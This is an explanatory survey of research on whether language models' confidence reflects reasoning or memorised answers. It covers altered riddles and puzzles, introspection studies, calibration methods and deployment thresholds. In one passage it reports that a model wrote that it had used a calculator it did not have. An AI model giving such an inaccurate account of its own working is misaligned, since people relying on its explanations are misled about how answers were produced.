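The host shows the ordinary sheep in half of all games, and in two thirds of those the contestant already has the valuable one. The right answer is therefore to keep the door, but several models answered "switch".

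None of the usual confidence scores depends on whether the model derived an answer or remembered it. A remembered "switch" can have as high a token probability as a derived one, and the model can repeat it just as consistently. Kumaran found that stated confidence mostly reflects the model's readiness to stand by its answer. Familiarity can also raise confidence directly, as when a famous researcher's name weakened Claude 3.5 Haiku's default refusal.

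### What models learn when they train to predict their accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, studied what a confidence score tracks when a model has learned to produce a good one. They trained ten open models of modest size to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. They measured accuracy as the probability the model gave to the right option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the researchers kept whole topics out of training for the final test.

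Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy on the held-out topics, with a correlation of 0.04. After training, the correlation was 0.73. Some of the improvement may come from a change of method, because the confidence after training came from a probe, a small added component that reads the model's internal activity, instead of a number the model wrote.

The trained confidence could be following accuracy or output consistency. Yax and colleagues calculated consistency directly from the probabilities of the options:

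$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}, \qquad H = -\sum_{j=1}^{M} p_j \log p_j$$

Here *M* is the number of options, *p*<sub>j</sub> is the probability of option *j*, and *H* is the entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability. Consistency is 0 when four options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability.

Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The entropy is 0.168 and log 4 is 1.386, so the consistency is 1 − 0.168/1.386, or 0.88. The consistency is the same whichever option is right, but the model's accuracy on the question is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong. A confidence score equal to the consistency would be 9 points too low in the first case and 87 points too high in the second.

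After Qwen3.5-9B had trained on medical questions, its confidence on new medical topics correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). It was highly confident on many questions where it reliably chose a wrong option, and it never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing. In arithmetic, accuracy had the stronger correlation with confidence, at 0.99 compared with 0.84 for consistency.

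Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how similar the test questions were to the training questions. The held-out arithmetic questions were easy multiplications, and the models had trained on harder multiplications and easy additions. The held-out medical topics, such as ophthalmology, were less similar to the training topics. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on medicine or general science, their confidence also followed consistency. Across 38,581 test questions, confidence followed accuracy less and consistency more as questions became less similar to the training questions. The correlation between this shift and distance from the training questions was 0.49, so distance accounts for about a quarter of the variation.

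These distances are measured from the questions used to train the model to estimate its accuracy, not from its pretraining data. The result therefore doesn't imply that a model's confidence is accurate whenever a task resembles its pretraining data.

Arithmetic may also be a special case. Knowing the right answer helps to predict low accuracy on a sum that the original model consistently gets wrong. Training on 108,000 sums may have made the added weights better at arithmetic than the original model, and the published comparisons don't rule this out.

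Consistency is a reasonable guide for a model whose consistent answers are usually right. The models learned to follow consistency early in training, and this carried over between subjects. They learned to follow accuracy later, and that did not carry over. But a model can give a wrong answer as consistently as a right one, and Yax and colleagues suggest that it may be unable to detect such errors by itself. Answering "switch" to the sheep puzzle every time would be an error of this kind.

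The models in this experiment answered multiple-choice questions without writing out their reasoning, and all but one had fewer than ten billion parameters. Written reasoning can bring up rival answers, as it did with Cleisthenes and Pericles, so a reasoning model might detect some errors that these models missed.

### Changing a familiar problem

Changing a well-known problem may show whether a model reasoned or followed a familiar pattern, even if its confidence doesn't. The tester changes the numbers, names or rules and checks whether accuracy falls. Two earlier studies made this approach popular. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) changed the rules, for example by asking for sums in base 9. GSM-Symbolic (2024) varied the names and quantities in 100 school word problems and added conditions. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026),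 which reuses those 100 problems, reports that a single added clause cut accuracy by up to 65% in GSM-Symbolic.

Models released soon afterwards still had large drops. In *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025), subtle changes to the conditions of elementary problems often cut performance by more than half. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 beat models without long reasoning on the original problems but not on the changed ones. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. Leading models were nearly perfect on the originals but much worse on the variants. The paper describes the models as "confidently" reproducing stock solutions, but the word refers to the tone of the answers, and the metric was accuracy.

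Riddles provide clearer evidence of stored answers. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) paired 30 popular riddles with versions that have no trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, because Sunday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and the answer is that Monday follows Sunday. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones, while 100 human participants averaged 50.5% and 80.5%. When the models got an altered riddle wrong, they had treated it as a trick question 91% of the time.

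Fascendini and colleagues also measured memorisation by giving each model the first 40% of a riddle and asking it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it (an odds ratio of 1.43) and the less likely it was to solve the altered version (0.76). Difficulty or bad wording alone should not make models do worse on altered riddles whose originals they had memorised better. But the models answered without extended reasoning, so the result may not apply to reasoning models in normal use.

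Disguising a problem without changing its structure tests whether a model can still find the right template when the story is new. In tests by Avena and colleagues, models were nearly perfect on most classic probability paradoxes, but their accuracy fell by more than 20% on average when the story changed. Models that didn't write out their reasoning did worst. Some of the stronger models recognised the original problem despite the disguise, so a good score on a disguised problem may still come partly from memory.

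### Whether confidence falls with accuracy

A fall in accuracy does less harm if confidence falls by the same amount. Most studies of altered problems record only accuracy, but a few also include some measure of confidence.

Yu and Zhou (2026), in *Caliper*, replaced the variable names in questions about cause and effect and left the probabilities and causal links unchanged. "Smoking" became X<sub>1</sub> and "cancer" became X<sub>2</sub>. On questions about the effects of an intervention, the average accuracy of five small models fell from 61.8% to 54.2%. Guessing gives about 50% accuracy on these yes-or-no questions, so the models lost nearly two thirds of their advantage over guessing. On questions whose original names were already nonsense words, replacing the names made almost no difference.

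Confidence, measured from token probabilities, fell most on questions where the new names turned a right answer into a wrong one. For Qwen2.5-14B, it fell by 13.5 points on those questions and by 2.5 points on questions where the answer stayed right. Part of this difference is automatic, because an answer that changes from yes to no has often only just crossed 50%, so its confidence is low. The drop could still serve as a warning when both versions of a question are available.

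Smaller changes to a question can affect calibration at only some levels of confidence. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) compares French questions with lightly and heavily altered versions. Among answers with 40% to 50% confidence, Qwen3-14B's average confidence was about 46% on both the originals and the heavily altered versions, but its accuracy fell from 51% to 34%. It went from 5 points underconfident to 12 points overconfident. The changes had little effect above 80% confidence.

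*Unsure but Certain* (2026) suggests that a model could misread a corrupted prompt as a coherent problem, solve that problem, and be confident in the solution. A standard language model had an average confidence of 0.901 in its right answers and 0.887 in its wrong ones. A diffusion model, which refines a whole passage in several rounds instead of writing from left to right, averaged 0.986 and 0.983. Something similar could happen with altered puzzles if a model treats the change as a mistake and restores the familiar version.

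Models' stated confidence seems to be lower when a question has certain faults. *HLE-Verified* (2026) covers Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, some of which contained errors. When the researchers repaired errors in the wording, the models' stated confidence rose by 2 to 11 points on average. But a well-made altered puzzle makes sense as written, so it may not lower confidence in the same way. Some models' confidence is also so high that it hardly reflects the question. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), small models' stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above their accuracy, averaged over several variants of each question.

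#### An irrelevant passage

The broadest test of recent models uses ratings of difficulty instead of confidence. For *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) wrote 60 graduate-level economics problems and gave them to 38 models with and without an irrelevant passage. The passage cut accuracy by 12.3 points. But when the models rated each version's difficulty from 1 to 10 in separate conversations, without solving it, they rated the versions with the passage 0.18 points easier on average.

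This difference in ratings could be due to chance (p = 0.071), and a difficulty rating is not a probability, so the evidence does not fully support the title. Still, there is no sign that the models recognised the passage as an obstacle. The table groups the problems by how hard each model rated the original version.

| Rated difficulty of the original | Accuracy without the passage | Accuracy with the passage | Never solved without the passage |
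|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 66.6% | 49.0% | 14% |
| Second | 67.7% | 53.4% | 13% |
| Third | 59.4% | 49.1% | 20% |
| Hardest | 38.1% | 32.0% | 42% |

The passage lowered accuracy most on the problems that the models had rated easiest. This is partly because accuracy cannot fall on a problem that a model never solves, and the hardest group had more of these problems. When Akimitsu kept only the problems that a model had solved at least half the time, the link between the rating and the drop in accuracy was half as strong and no longer statistically significant.

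Output consistency was not a useful warning sign either. Models that reason by default lost 11 points of accuracy and became slightly less consistent across five attempts. Models with no reasoning mode lost 14 points but became slightly more consistent, often repeating the same wrong answer. Akimitsu had turned off random sampling, which makes repeated answers more alike, so agreement might have fallen further with random sampling on.

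None of these studies measures the calibration of a leading 2026 model's stated probability of being right on familiar puzzles that have been changed so that the usual answer is wrong. The riddle and probability studies include suitable questions but no confidence scores, so nobody yet knows how well calibrated the strongest models are on them.

### Asking the model how it found the answer

A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can be wrong even when the answer is right, so asking the model may not reveal whether it remembered the answer or worked it out. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One internal pathway estimated the sum while another calculated the last digit, 5, and together they produced 95. But the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

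Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations but had to find its own way to add. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) points out that the schoolbook method is also awkward for a language model, because it runs from right to left while the model writes from left to right. In a long sum, the model may have to write the first digits before it has worked out the carries that affect them.

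A model's written working is not conclusive evidence either. When Anthropic researchers had the same model find the square root of 0.64, its internal activity matched the working it wrote. But when they asked for the cosine of 23423, which the model could not calculate directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator it did not have.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025) argue in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* that a model's account of how it wrote a creative piece does not count as introspection. They do accept a case in which a model correctly inferred its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses tokens.

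Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, altered models' internal activity to represent a chosen concept and then asked the models about their internal states. Lindsey concludes that the models have a limited ability to introspect, although many of their apparent reports are made up. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) calls this conclusion too strong. It counts a report as introspection only if the report depends on internal states beyond what the prompt reveals and comes from a representation of the model's own processing, such as "my answer was produced by guessing".

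*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adds some support for Lindsey. The researchers changed a model's internal activity at known positions and identified components that affected whether the model reported a change and where it said the change was. They left the visible text unchanged, so the reports must have depended on something internal.

Detecting a change that researchers have planted is different from knowing whether an answer came from memory. Testing the second ability requires some answers whose origin is already known. Answers to riddles that the model can continue word for word probably come from memory, and answers to newly written problems would provide the contrast. The model's reports would add to the evidence from altered problems only if they distinguished the two kinds of answer better than another model's guesses did.

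### Matching and reasoning as a matter of degree

One objection to these tests is that pattern matching and reasoning are not separate processes. Long division follows a template, but most people would call it reasoning. Claude's method for 36 + 59 combined a rough estimate with a familiar fact about last digits, but such a method can solve sums the model has never seen.

Fascendini and colleagues consider a related objection, that looking for a trick is rational because most riddle-like questions have one. They reply that the models still failed to check whether a given question needed a trick. The models did respond to the content to some extent, since they looked for a trick in 83% of the real riddles and 50% of the altered ones. In *Recitation over Reasoning*, models that scored higher on the original problems also tended to score higher on the changed ones (a correlation of about 0.72),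 so the same ability seems to help with both.

A more useful question for calibration is how far a problem can depart from familiar ones before accuracy falls, and whether confidence falls with it. Newer models can handle larger departures in at least some respects. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* reports that, on the 100 school problems behind GSM-Symbolic, changes in format and wording had little effect on the stronger models, and that only GPT-4o mini's accuracy collapsed when the problems included distracting material. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop on the altered riddles.

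*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested models on competition mathematics problems scrambled in 13 ways, such as reversing the words or writing the text in a zigzag, with instructions for decoding them. GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, while two of the open models lost about half. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused to process the scrambled text. These results are good evidence of robustness to format but weaker evidence against memorisation, because the numbers and answers were unchanged, so a model could decode a problem, recognise it and recall the answer.

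Changes to content still lower accuracy. In *Caliper*, nine larger open models lost 6.7 points on average when the names changed, almost as much as the small models did, and those from 2025 and 2026 did no better than those from 2024. However, Yu and Zhou had the models answer directly, without written reasoning. Akimitsu's irrelevant passage lowered accuracy for 37 of 38 models, including those that reason by default. Strong models may handle distractions in school problems because those problems are now easy for them, while graduate-level economics leaves less room for error.

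Recalling stored answers also cannot explain everything these models do. Avena and colleagues acknowledge that language models have contributed to research mathematics, and a new result cannot have been in the training data. Its proof may still rely on familiar methods, as mathematicians' proofs usually do.

### Using matched pairs to measure the effect of familiarity

A tester can measure how familiarity affects confidence by pairing each well-known problem with altered versions of it.

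| Change | Is the familiar answer still right? | A fall in accuracy suggests reliance on |
|---|---|---|
| New names or a new story | Yes | Familiar wording |
| New numbers | Usually not | A stored answer |
| A new rule | No | A stored answer or template |

The most informative errors occur when the model gives the original problem's answer to the altered one. A mistake in the working would rarely produce exactly that answer, so the tester should count these errors separately. If the model repeats the original answer in most of ten attempts, its output consistency is misleading on that problem.

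The tester should present the two versions in separate conversations, ask for confidence in the same words each time, and compare the change in confidence with the change in accuracy. Suppose a model is 95% accurate on the originals with 92% confidence, and 60% accurate on the altered versions with 88% confidence. Accuracy has fallen by 35 points and confidence by only 4, so the model has gone from 3 points underconfident to 28 points overconfident.

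This change alone does not prove that familiarity misled the model, because models are more overconfident on any problem they find harder, which is called the hard-easy effect. The test therefore needs a third set of new problems that resemble no well-known puzzle and on which the model is also about 60% accurate. If its confidence is 75% on these problems and 88% on the altered puzzles, familiarity may have added about 13 points. If its confidence is 88% on both sets, difficulty is enough to explain the overconfidence.

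## Correcting confidence, and what carries over between domains

When a test shows that a model is 28 points overconfident on altered puzzles, the simplest correction is to lower the confidence it reports. This helps only if later questions need the same correction. Methods range from a formula applied after the model answers to retraining on thousands of problems, and none works equally well in every domain.

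### Rescaling the numbers

Temperature scaling corrects a confidence *c* by dividing its log-odds by a number *T*:

$$\text{corrected confidence} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-L/T}}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

A *T* above 1 moves every confidence towards 50%. (This *T* is separate from the temperature setting for choosing tokens.) A stated confidence of 95% has log-odds of 2.94. Dividing by a *T* of 1.5 gives 1.96, which corresponds to a confidence of 88%. That is the right correction for a domain where answers given with 95% confidence are right 88% of the time. If such answers are right only 60% of the time, the log-odds have to fall to 0.405, so *T* must be about 7.3.

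| *T* | Corrected confidence | Overconfidence where 88% are right | Overconfidence where 60% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.88 | 0 | +28 points |
| 2.8 | 0.74 | −14 points | +14 points |
| 7.3 | 0.60 | −28 points | 0 |

A tester who fitted *T* to an equal mixture of the two domains would get the middle row. Overconfidence across the mixture would be zero, but the model would be miscalibrated by 14 points in both domains.

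Differences this large occur in practice. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested eleven open models on school science (ARC-Challenge) and on questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). The best *T* was 0.97 on science and 8.94 on misconceptions for Qwen2.5-7B, and 3.24 and 57.8 for Gemma 3 4B. Differences in accuracy probably explain much of the gap, because every model's median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% on both sets, while Qwen's accuracy fell from 88% on science to 69% on misconceptions.

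A *T* fitted for one kind of question doesn't transfer between models, either. Where temperature scaling was workable, one *T* for everything gave an average ECE of 0.157, and one *T* per question set, shared across models, gave 0.155. Fitting *T* separately for each model and question set reduced it to 0.072. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) also treats refitting for each new domain as necessary.

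Temperature scaling cannot move a confidence from above 50% to below it, because dividing the log-odds by a positive *T* never changes their sign. If a model is right on 25% of questions and always states more than 50%, its ECE will stay above 0.25 whatever the value of *T*. Eight of Shen's 22 combinations of model and question set had this problem. Platt scaling avoids it by adding a constant to the log-odds as well as multiplying them. On science questions, Gemma 3 1B had an ECE of 0.687 before correction, 0.262 with temperature scaling and 0.030 with Platt scaling. But the corrected confidences were almost useless for finding errors. The AUROC was only 0.516, so the corrected model must have given nearly every answer a confidence close to its 25.5% accuracy, much as the flat model gave every answer 0.55.

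Answers given with exactly 100% confidence need special treatment because their log-odds are infinite. In Dai and Wang's test, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 79% of such answers. The right *T* for these answers is about 3.5 if the tester first lowers 100% to 99%, and about 5.2 if the tester lowers it to 99.9%. A published *T* is therefore hard to reuse without knowing how such answers were handled.

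Isotonic regression is more flexible, replacing the formula with a series of steps that never go down as stated confidence rises. In their work on capability, Yang and colleagues used it to lower one model's Brier score from 0.288 to 0.168 on TriviaQA, but only from 0.048 to 0.038 on school mathematics, where there was much less to correct. The steps can also merge different levels of confidence. In Shen's tests, they reduced about 20 distinct values to five on average.

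Temperature scaling and Platt scaling (with a positive multiplier) keep the answers in the same order of confidence, so they leave AUROC unchanged. They can correct a model that is too confident about all its logic answers, but not one whose confidence doesn't distinguish its right logic answers from its wrong ones.

### Combining repeated samples

Agreement between repeated answers needs no labelled data, but it multiplies the computation required for every question. Müller and colleagues found it the most reliable measure for long answers, though it misses errors that a model makes consistently.

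A tester with some labelled questions can rescale agreement between samples in the same way as stated confidence, by recording how often answers are right when eight or nine out of ten samples match. Each domain also needs its own record, because nine matching samples may mean 90% accuracy in arithmetic but far less on questions where the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

More elaborate combinations can fail on particular models. In *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026) tested DINCO, which combines agreement and the model's confidence in rival answers. It takes about ten times as much computation as a single answer. For Llama 3.2 3B, it raised AUROC from 0.510 to 0.762 and reduced ECE from 0.170 to 0.101, but for Gemma 2 2B, it worsened ECE from 0.256 to 0.408.

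Confidence can also reduce the number of samples needed when a model answers by voting. In *EpiCaR* (2026), a model trained for both reasoning and calibration, using 10 samples with votes weighted by confidence, matched the accuracy of a differently trained model using 30 unweighted votes.

### Fine-tuning a model to state its confidence

Fine-tuning builds the correction into the model, so each question again needs only one answer. In *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) trained GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B on a mixture of academic multiple-choice questions, school mathematics and trivia. They sampled several answers to each question, measured how much the answers agreed, and calculated how often answers with that level of agreement were right. They then trained the model to state that figure as its confidence. The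 method needs answers marked right or wrong to connect agreement with accuracy.

Calibration improved greatly on new questions from the same sets. GPT-4.1 mini's ECE on school mathematics fell from 0.75 to 0.06. The model had mostly stated confidence between 85% and 95%, so an ECE of 0.75 means it got only about 10% to 20% of these easy problems right. It was presumably answering without written working, so the result may not apply to a model that works problems out.

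The next table shows how GPT-4.1 mini did on three sets that were not in the training mixture. Each cell gives ECE, then AUROC.

| Question set | Before training | Trained to rate answers | Trained to rate and compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.10, 0.67 | 0.18, 0.73 | 0.13, 0.76 |
| MetaMedQA (medicine) | 0.23, 0.71 | 0.18, 0.75 | 0.15, 0.79 |
| LegalBench (law) | 0.33, 0.58 | 0.20, 0.63 | 0.15, 0.66 |

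Training the model to rate single answers improved its calibration in medicine and law. On misconceptions, where calibration was already good, expected calibration error (ECE) rose, though not significantly. AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, rose on all three sets, so the model had learned to do more than lower its confidence.

The last column adds training on a related skill, choosing which of two questions the model is more likely to answer correctly. Training only on rating single answers generally did not improve these choices, and training only on comparisons did not improve AUROC for single-answer ratings. Training on both skills improved ratings in new domains for both models, but it improved comparisons only for GPT-4.1 mini. A developer who wants a model to choose which of two tasks to pass to a person should therefore train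 and test that choice directly.

### Reasoning and retrieval

*Confidence is Not Universal* (2026) found less favourable results for transfer between domains. It divides tasks into those that depend on reasoning and those in which the model has to retrieve or copy information. Training on confidence carried over within each group, but training on one group made both calibration and accuracy worse on the other.

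The proposed explanation is that a single confidence score has to cover two kinds of uncertainty. A model may have the right figures but make a mistake in the calculation, or it may copy a date correctly from the wrong paragraph. The paper calls these reasoning uncertainty and evidence localization uncertainty. Separating them restored transfer between the families with ordinary fine-tuning. The term "evidence localization" suggests tasks with a text to search, so the result may not apply to trivia answered from memory.

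The two studies are compatible, because Steyvers and colleagues trained on a mixture that already included mathematics and trivia. When they trained the comparison skill on only one of their three sets, it improved little or not at all on the others, and training on trivia sometimes made comparisons of mathematics questions worse.

*Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by most of the same researchers, measured transfer within reasoning. They sampled ten answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems and trained small models to state the share of those answers that were correct. For Llama 3.2 3B, ECE fell from 0.473 to 0.178 on harder mathematics and from 0.225 to 0.065 on school science. Accuracy on the harder mathematics also rose by 15 points, which could account for about half of the ECE improvement there. The model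 began to check its work more often when its confidence was low, although the training had targeted only the confidence number.

A control experiment in the same paper shows why ECE alone is weak evidence of learning. When Jang and colleagues assigned the confidence labels at random, ECE on school mathematics was only 0.05 worse than with the correct labels, or about 0.11, still well below the untrained model's 0.21. Much of the improvement in ECE evidently required no ability to judge individual answers. AUROC tests that ability better, and it rose from 0.51 to 0.81 with the correct labels.

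### Rewarding calibrated answers

Ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning gives a model one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, whatever its confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier score from that reward. They call the method RLCR. For a confidence *q* and a mark *y* of 1 or 0, the reward is

$$y - (q-y)^2$$

The penalty for a wrong answer is 0.81 points at 90% confidence and 0.01 at 10%. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states confidence *q*, the average reward is *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². This is highest when *q* equals *p*. The reward is then *p*², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

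With a logarithmic score instead of the Brier score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would get −0.19 on average, even with perfectly calibrated confidence. A wrong answer with 0% confidence would get zero, so the model could do better by answering wrongly on purpose.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and separately on 15,000 mathematics problems. The table gives ECE on the training domain and average ECE on the other question sets.

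| Training | HotpotQA | Six other sets | Mathematics | Five other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

RLCR roughly halved the calibration error outside the training domain, while ordinary reinforcement learning increased it. But RLCR's ECE there was still 0.21, seven times its ECE on HotpotQA. Asking the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence helped much less, reducing its ECE on the six other datasets from 0.46 to 0.39.

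An average over several test sets can hide a failure on one kind of question. In *TTCL*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR on 14,000 mathematics problems and tested it on mathematics and factual questions.

| Question set | Accuracy after training | ECE before training | ECE after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 81% | 0.338 | 0.080 |
| AIME 2025 (harder competition mathematics) | 28% | 0.789 | 0.141 |
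| TriviaQA | 26% | 0.735 | 0.599 |
| Natural Questions (facts) | 13% | 0.873 | 0.730 |

The AIME and TriviaQA rows make a fair comparison because the model had similar accuracy and ECE on both before training. Difficulty therefore can't explain why training corrected the model's calibration on AIME but left most of the error on TriviaQA. The figures imply that the model was still overconfident on TriviaQA after training, with an average confidence of about 86%, compared with roughly 42% on AIME. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, but the 2024 and 2026 competitions gave similar results.

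Training on facts carried over much better. After training on 10,000 factual questions, Qwen3-4B had an ECE of 0.103 on AMC and 0.322 on AIME 2025, compared with 0.131 and 0.311 after training on mathematics. This result conflicts with the harm between families reported in *Confidence is Not Universal*, at least for this method and one small model. This may be because the factual questions were so hard that the model had to learn to give low confidence, but nobody has tested this.

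*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni and colleagues, 2026), which uses reinforcement learning, also reports gains on unseen tasks. So does *ADVICE* (2025), which fine-tunes a model to make its confidence depend on the answer it gave. How much these gains mean depends on how unfamiliar the tasks are, because Yax and colleagues found that trained confidence follows accuracy less closely as questions become less similar to the training questions.

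Better calibration doesn't prove that a model has learned to judge its own reasoning. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images, before and after several kinds of calibration training, including RLCR. After training, the models' confidence remained largely independent of the reasoning they had written.

### Adapting without labels

Two methods from 2026 adjust a model using questions from the new domain, without access to the correct answers. SECL, introduced by Hedna and colleagues, relies on small models often being better at judging an answer than at stating their confidence in it. The model gives the probability that its answer is true, and does the same for several rival answers. SECL compares these probabilities and moves the model's stated confidence a small step towards the result. It does this for 50 questions at a time, whenever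 a change in the model's token probabilities suggests that the kind of question has changed.

Hedna and colleagues gave four small models 2,000 questions from four domains, one domain after another. ECE fell by 56% to 78% overall, but it rose slightly on school science for three models. Reversing the order of the domains weakened the effect. For Llama 3.1 8B, ECE fell from 0.225 to 0.083 in the original order but only to 0.189 in reverse. AUROC fell for three of the four models. The method also needs time to adapt. Adjusting on 20 questions at a time instead of 50 more than doubled Llama 3.2 3B's ECE, from 0.050 to 0.114.

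TTCL, from Zhang and colleagues, trains a model using the agreement among its own answers. It samples 32 answers to each question, rewards the model for giving the most common one, and trains it to state each answer's share of the samples as its confidence in that answer. Applied to the model that had trained on mathematics, TTCL greatly reduced ECE, from 0.730 to 0.290 on Natural Questions and from 0.599 to 0.426 on TriviaQA. The model was still badly calibrated on both.

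Agreement does not always work as a training target. When Hedna and colleagues used it in SECL, Llama 3.2 3B's ECE rose from 0.170 without training to 0.432. This is likely because most of their questions were multiple-choice, where a model can easily choose the same wrong option ten times. A method that needs no labels can therefore make calibration worse without any sign to the user.

### How many labelled examples a new domain needs

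Shen fitted each correction to 200 labelled questions. With Platt scaling, ECE on new questions from the same set then ranged from 0.015 to 0.116. The main limit is how precisely a sample shows the model's accuracy. The 95% margin of error for an accuracy *a* measured on *n* questions is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

At 60% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is 14 points with 50 questions, 7 points with 200 and 3 points with 1,000. For the model that always states 0.95, a sample of 200 is consistent with any *T* from about 4 to 23, but across that range the corrected confidence varies only between 53% and 67%.

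Two hundred questions are therefore enough to correct a large error in the overall level of confidence, but not to check each band. If the answers are spread evenly over ten bands, each band has only 20, and its margin of error is about 21 points at 60% accuracy. Estimating AUROC for a very accurate model takes more questions, because a model with 95% accuracy makes only about ten errors in 200. More questions are also needed to guarantee a maximum error rate for answers above a confidence threshold. With 200 questions, Shen could guarantee an error rate below 20% for only three of the 22 combinations, and below 10% for none.

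A correction can't be fairly tested on the questions used to fit it, so a new domain needs a second labelled set of at least similar size. SECL and TTCL don't need labels for fitting, but testing them still does, because measuring ECE requires knowing which answers were right.

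## Deciding where to rely on a model's confidence

A deployer who has measured a model's confidence, and perhaps corrected it, still has to decide which answers to act on. That depends on the cost of an error. Suppose that acting on a right answer gains 1 unit, acting on a wrong one loses *c* units, and not acting gains nothing. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, acting on it gains on average

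$$p - c\,(1-p) = (1+c)\,p - c$$

Acting on an answer has a positive expected value when *p*, the probability that the answer is correct, exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*), where *c* is the harm from an error divided by the benefit from a success. If an error does nine times as much harm as a success does good, the deployer should act only when *p* is above 0.90.

A stated confidence of 0.95 clears that threshold. Acting on answers with this confidence gains an average of 0.40 per case if 94% of them are right, but loses 2.00 per case if only 70% are. The coding models tested by Barkan and colleagues lost money in a similar way, by accepting contracts based on overconfident estimates.

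### One average for a mixed workload

Suppose 90% of a workload is factual questions with a 1-point gap between confidence and accuracy, and 10% is logic questions with a 25-point gap. The pooled gap is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 25 = 3.4 points, which looks harmless even though the model's confidence is unreliable on the logic questions.

| Questions | Share | Stated confidence | Accuracy | Gain per case | Gain per 100 cases of all work |
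|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 90% | 0.95 | 94% | +0.40 | +36 |
| Logic | 10% | 0.95 | 70% | −2.00 | −20 |
| All | 100% | 0.95 | 91.6% | +0.16 | +16 |

Leaving out the logic questions would more than double the gain, even though a pooled accuracy above 0.90 seems to justify acting on every answer. The pooled result also depends on the mix of work, and acting on every answer loses money if logic questions grow to more than a sixth of the workload.

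According to *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), in the worst case a group that makes up a share *p* of the cases can have an error rate up to 1/*p* times the overall limit. An overall limit of 5% could therefore allow a 50% error rate in a tenth of the cases.

In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the mix of easy and hard questions changes. They let small models decline science questions and set one threshold for each model, aiming for an error rate of at most 10% on the questions it answered. Hard questions made up a third of the labelled set but half of the test set. Qwen3-4B exceeded the limit in 47% of trials and Llama 3.1 8B in 32%. With a separate threshold for each level of difficulty, neither model exceeded it in any trial.

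Qwen's average error rate with the single threshold was 9.9%, so many of the breaches were probably small. A stricter method, which also allows for the risk of testing several groups at once, gave more protection but cut the share of questions Qwen answered from 85% to 48% when the mix of questions had not changed.

Lazem and Teahan (2026), in *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?*, found a similar problem in checks of information taken from patient records. They let compressed models replace full-size ones when the expected disagreement was at most 5%. Overall disagreement stayed below 4%, but one compressed model disagreed with the full version on 17.4% of the items it rejected. These figures measure agreement with the full model, which could also be wrong.

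### How narrow the kinds should be

A deployer should therefore start by listing the kinds of question its assistant must answer. An assistant that handles insurance claims may have to recall what a term means, know this year's payment limit, calculate a payout, and judge whether it can settle the claim without help. Each of these needs a separate test, even when all four come up in one conversation with a customer.

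Even a single subject can be too broad a category for deciding whether to rely on a model's confidence. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez et al., 2025) tested four models on 316 tasks from 31 datasets in areas such as medicine, finance and transport. Each task hid one column of a table, and the model estimated the probability of the hidden value from the rest of the row. The paper used AUROC to measure how well these probabilities separated rows with the outcome from rows without it.

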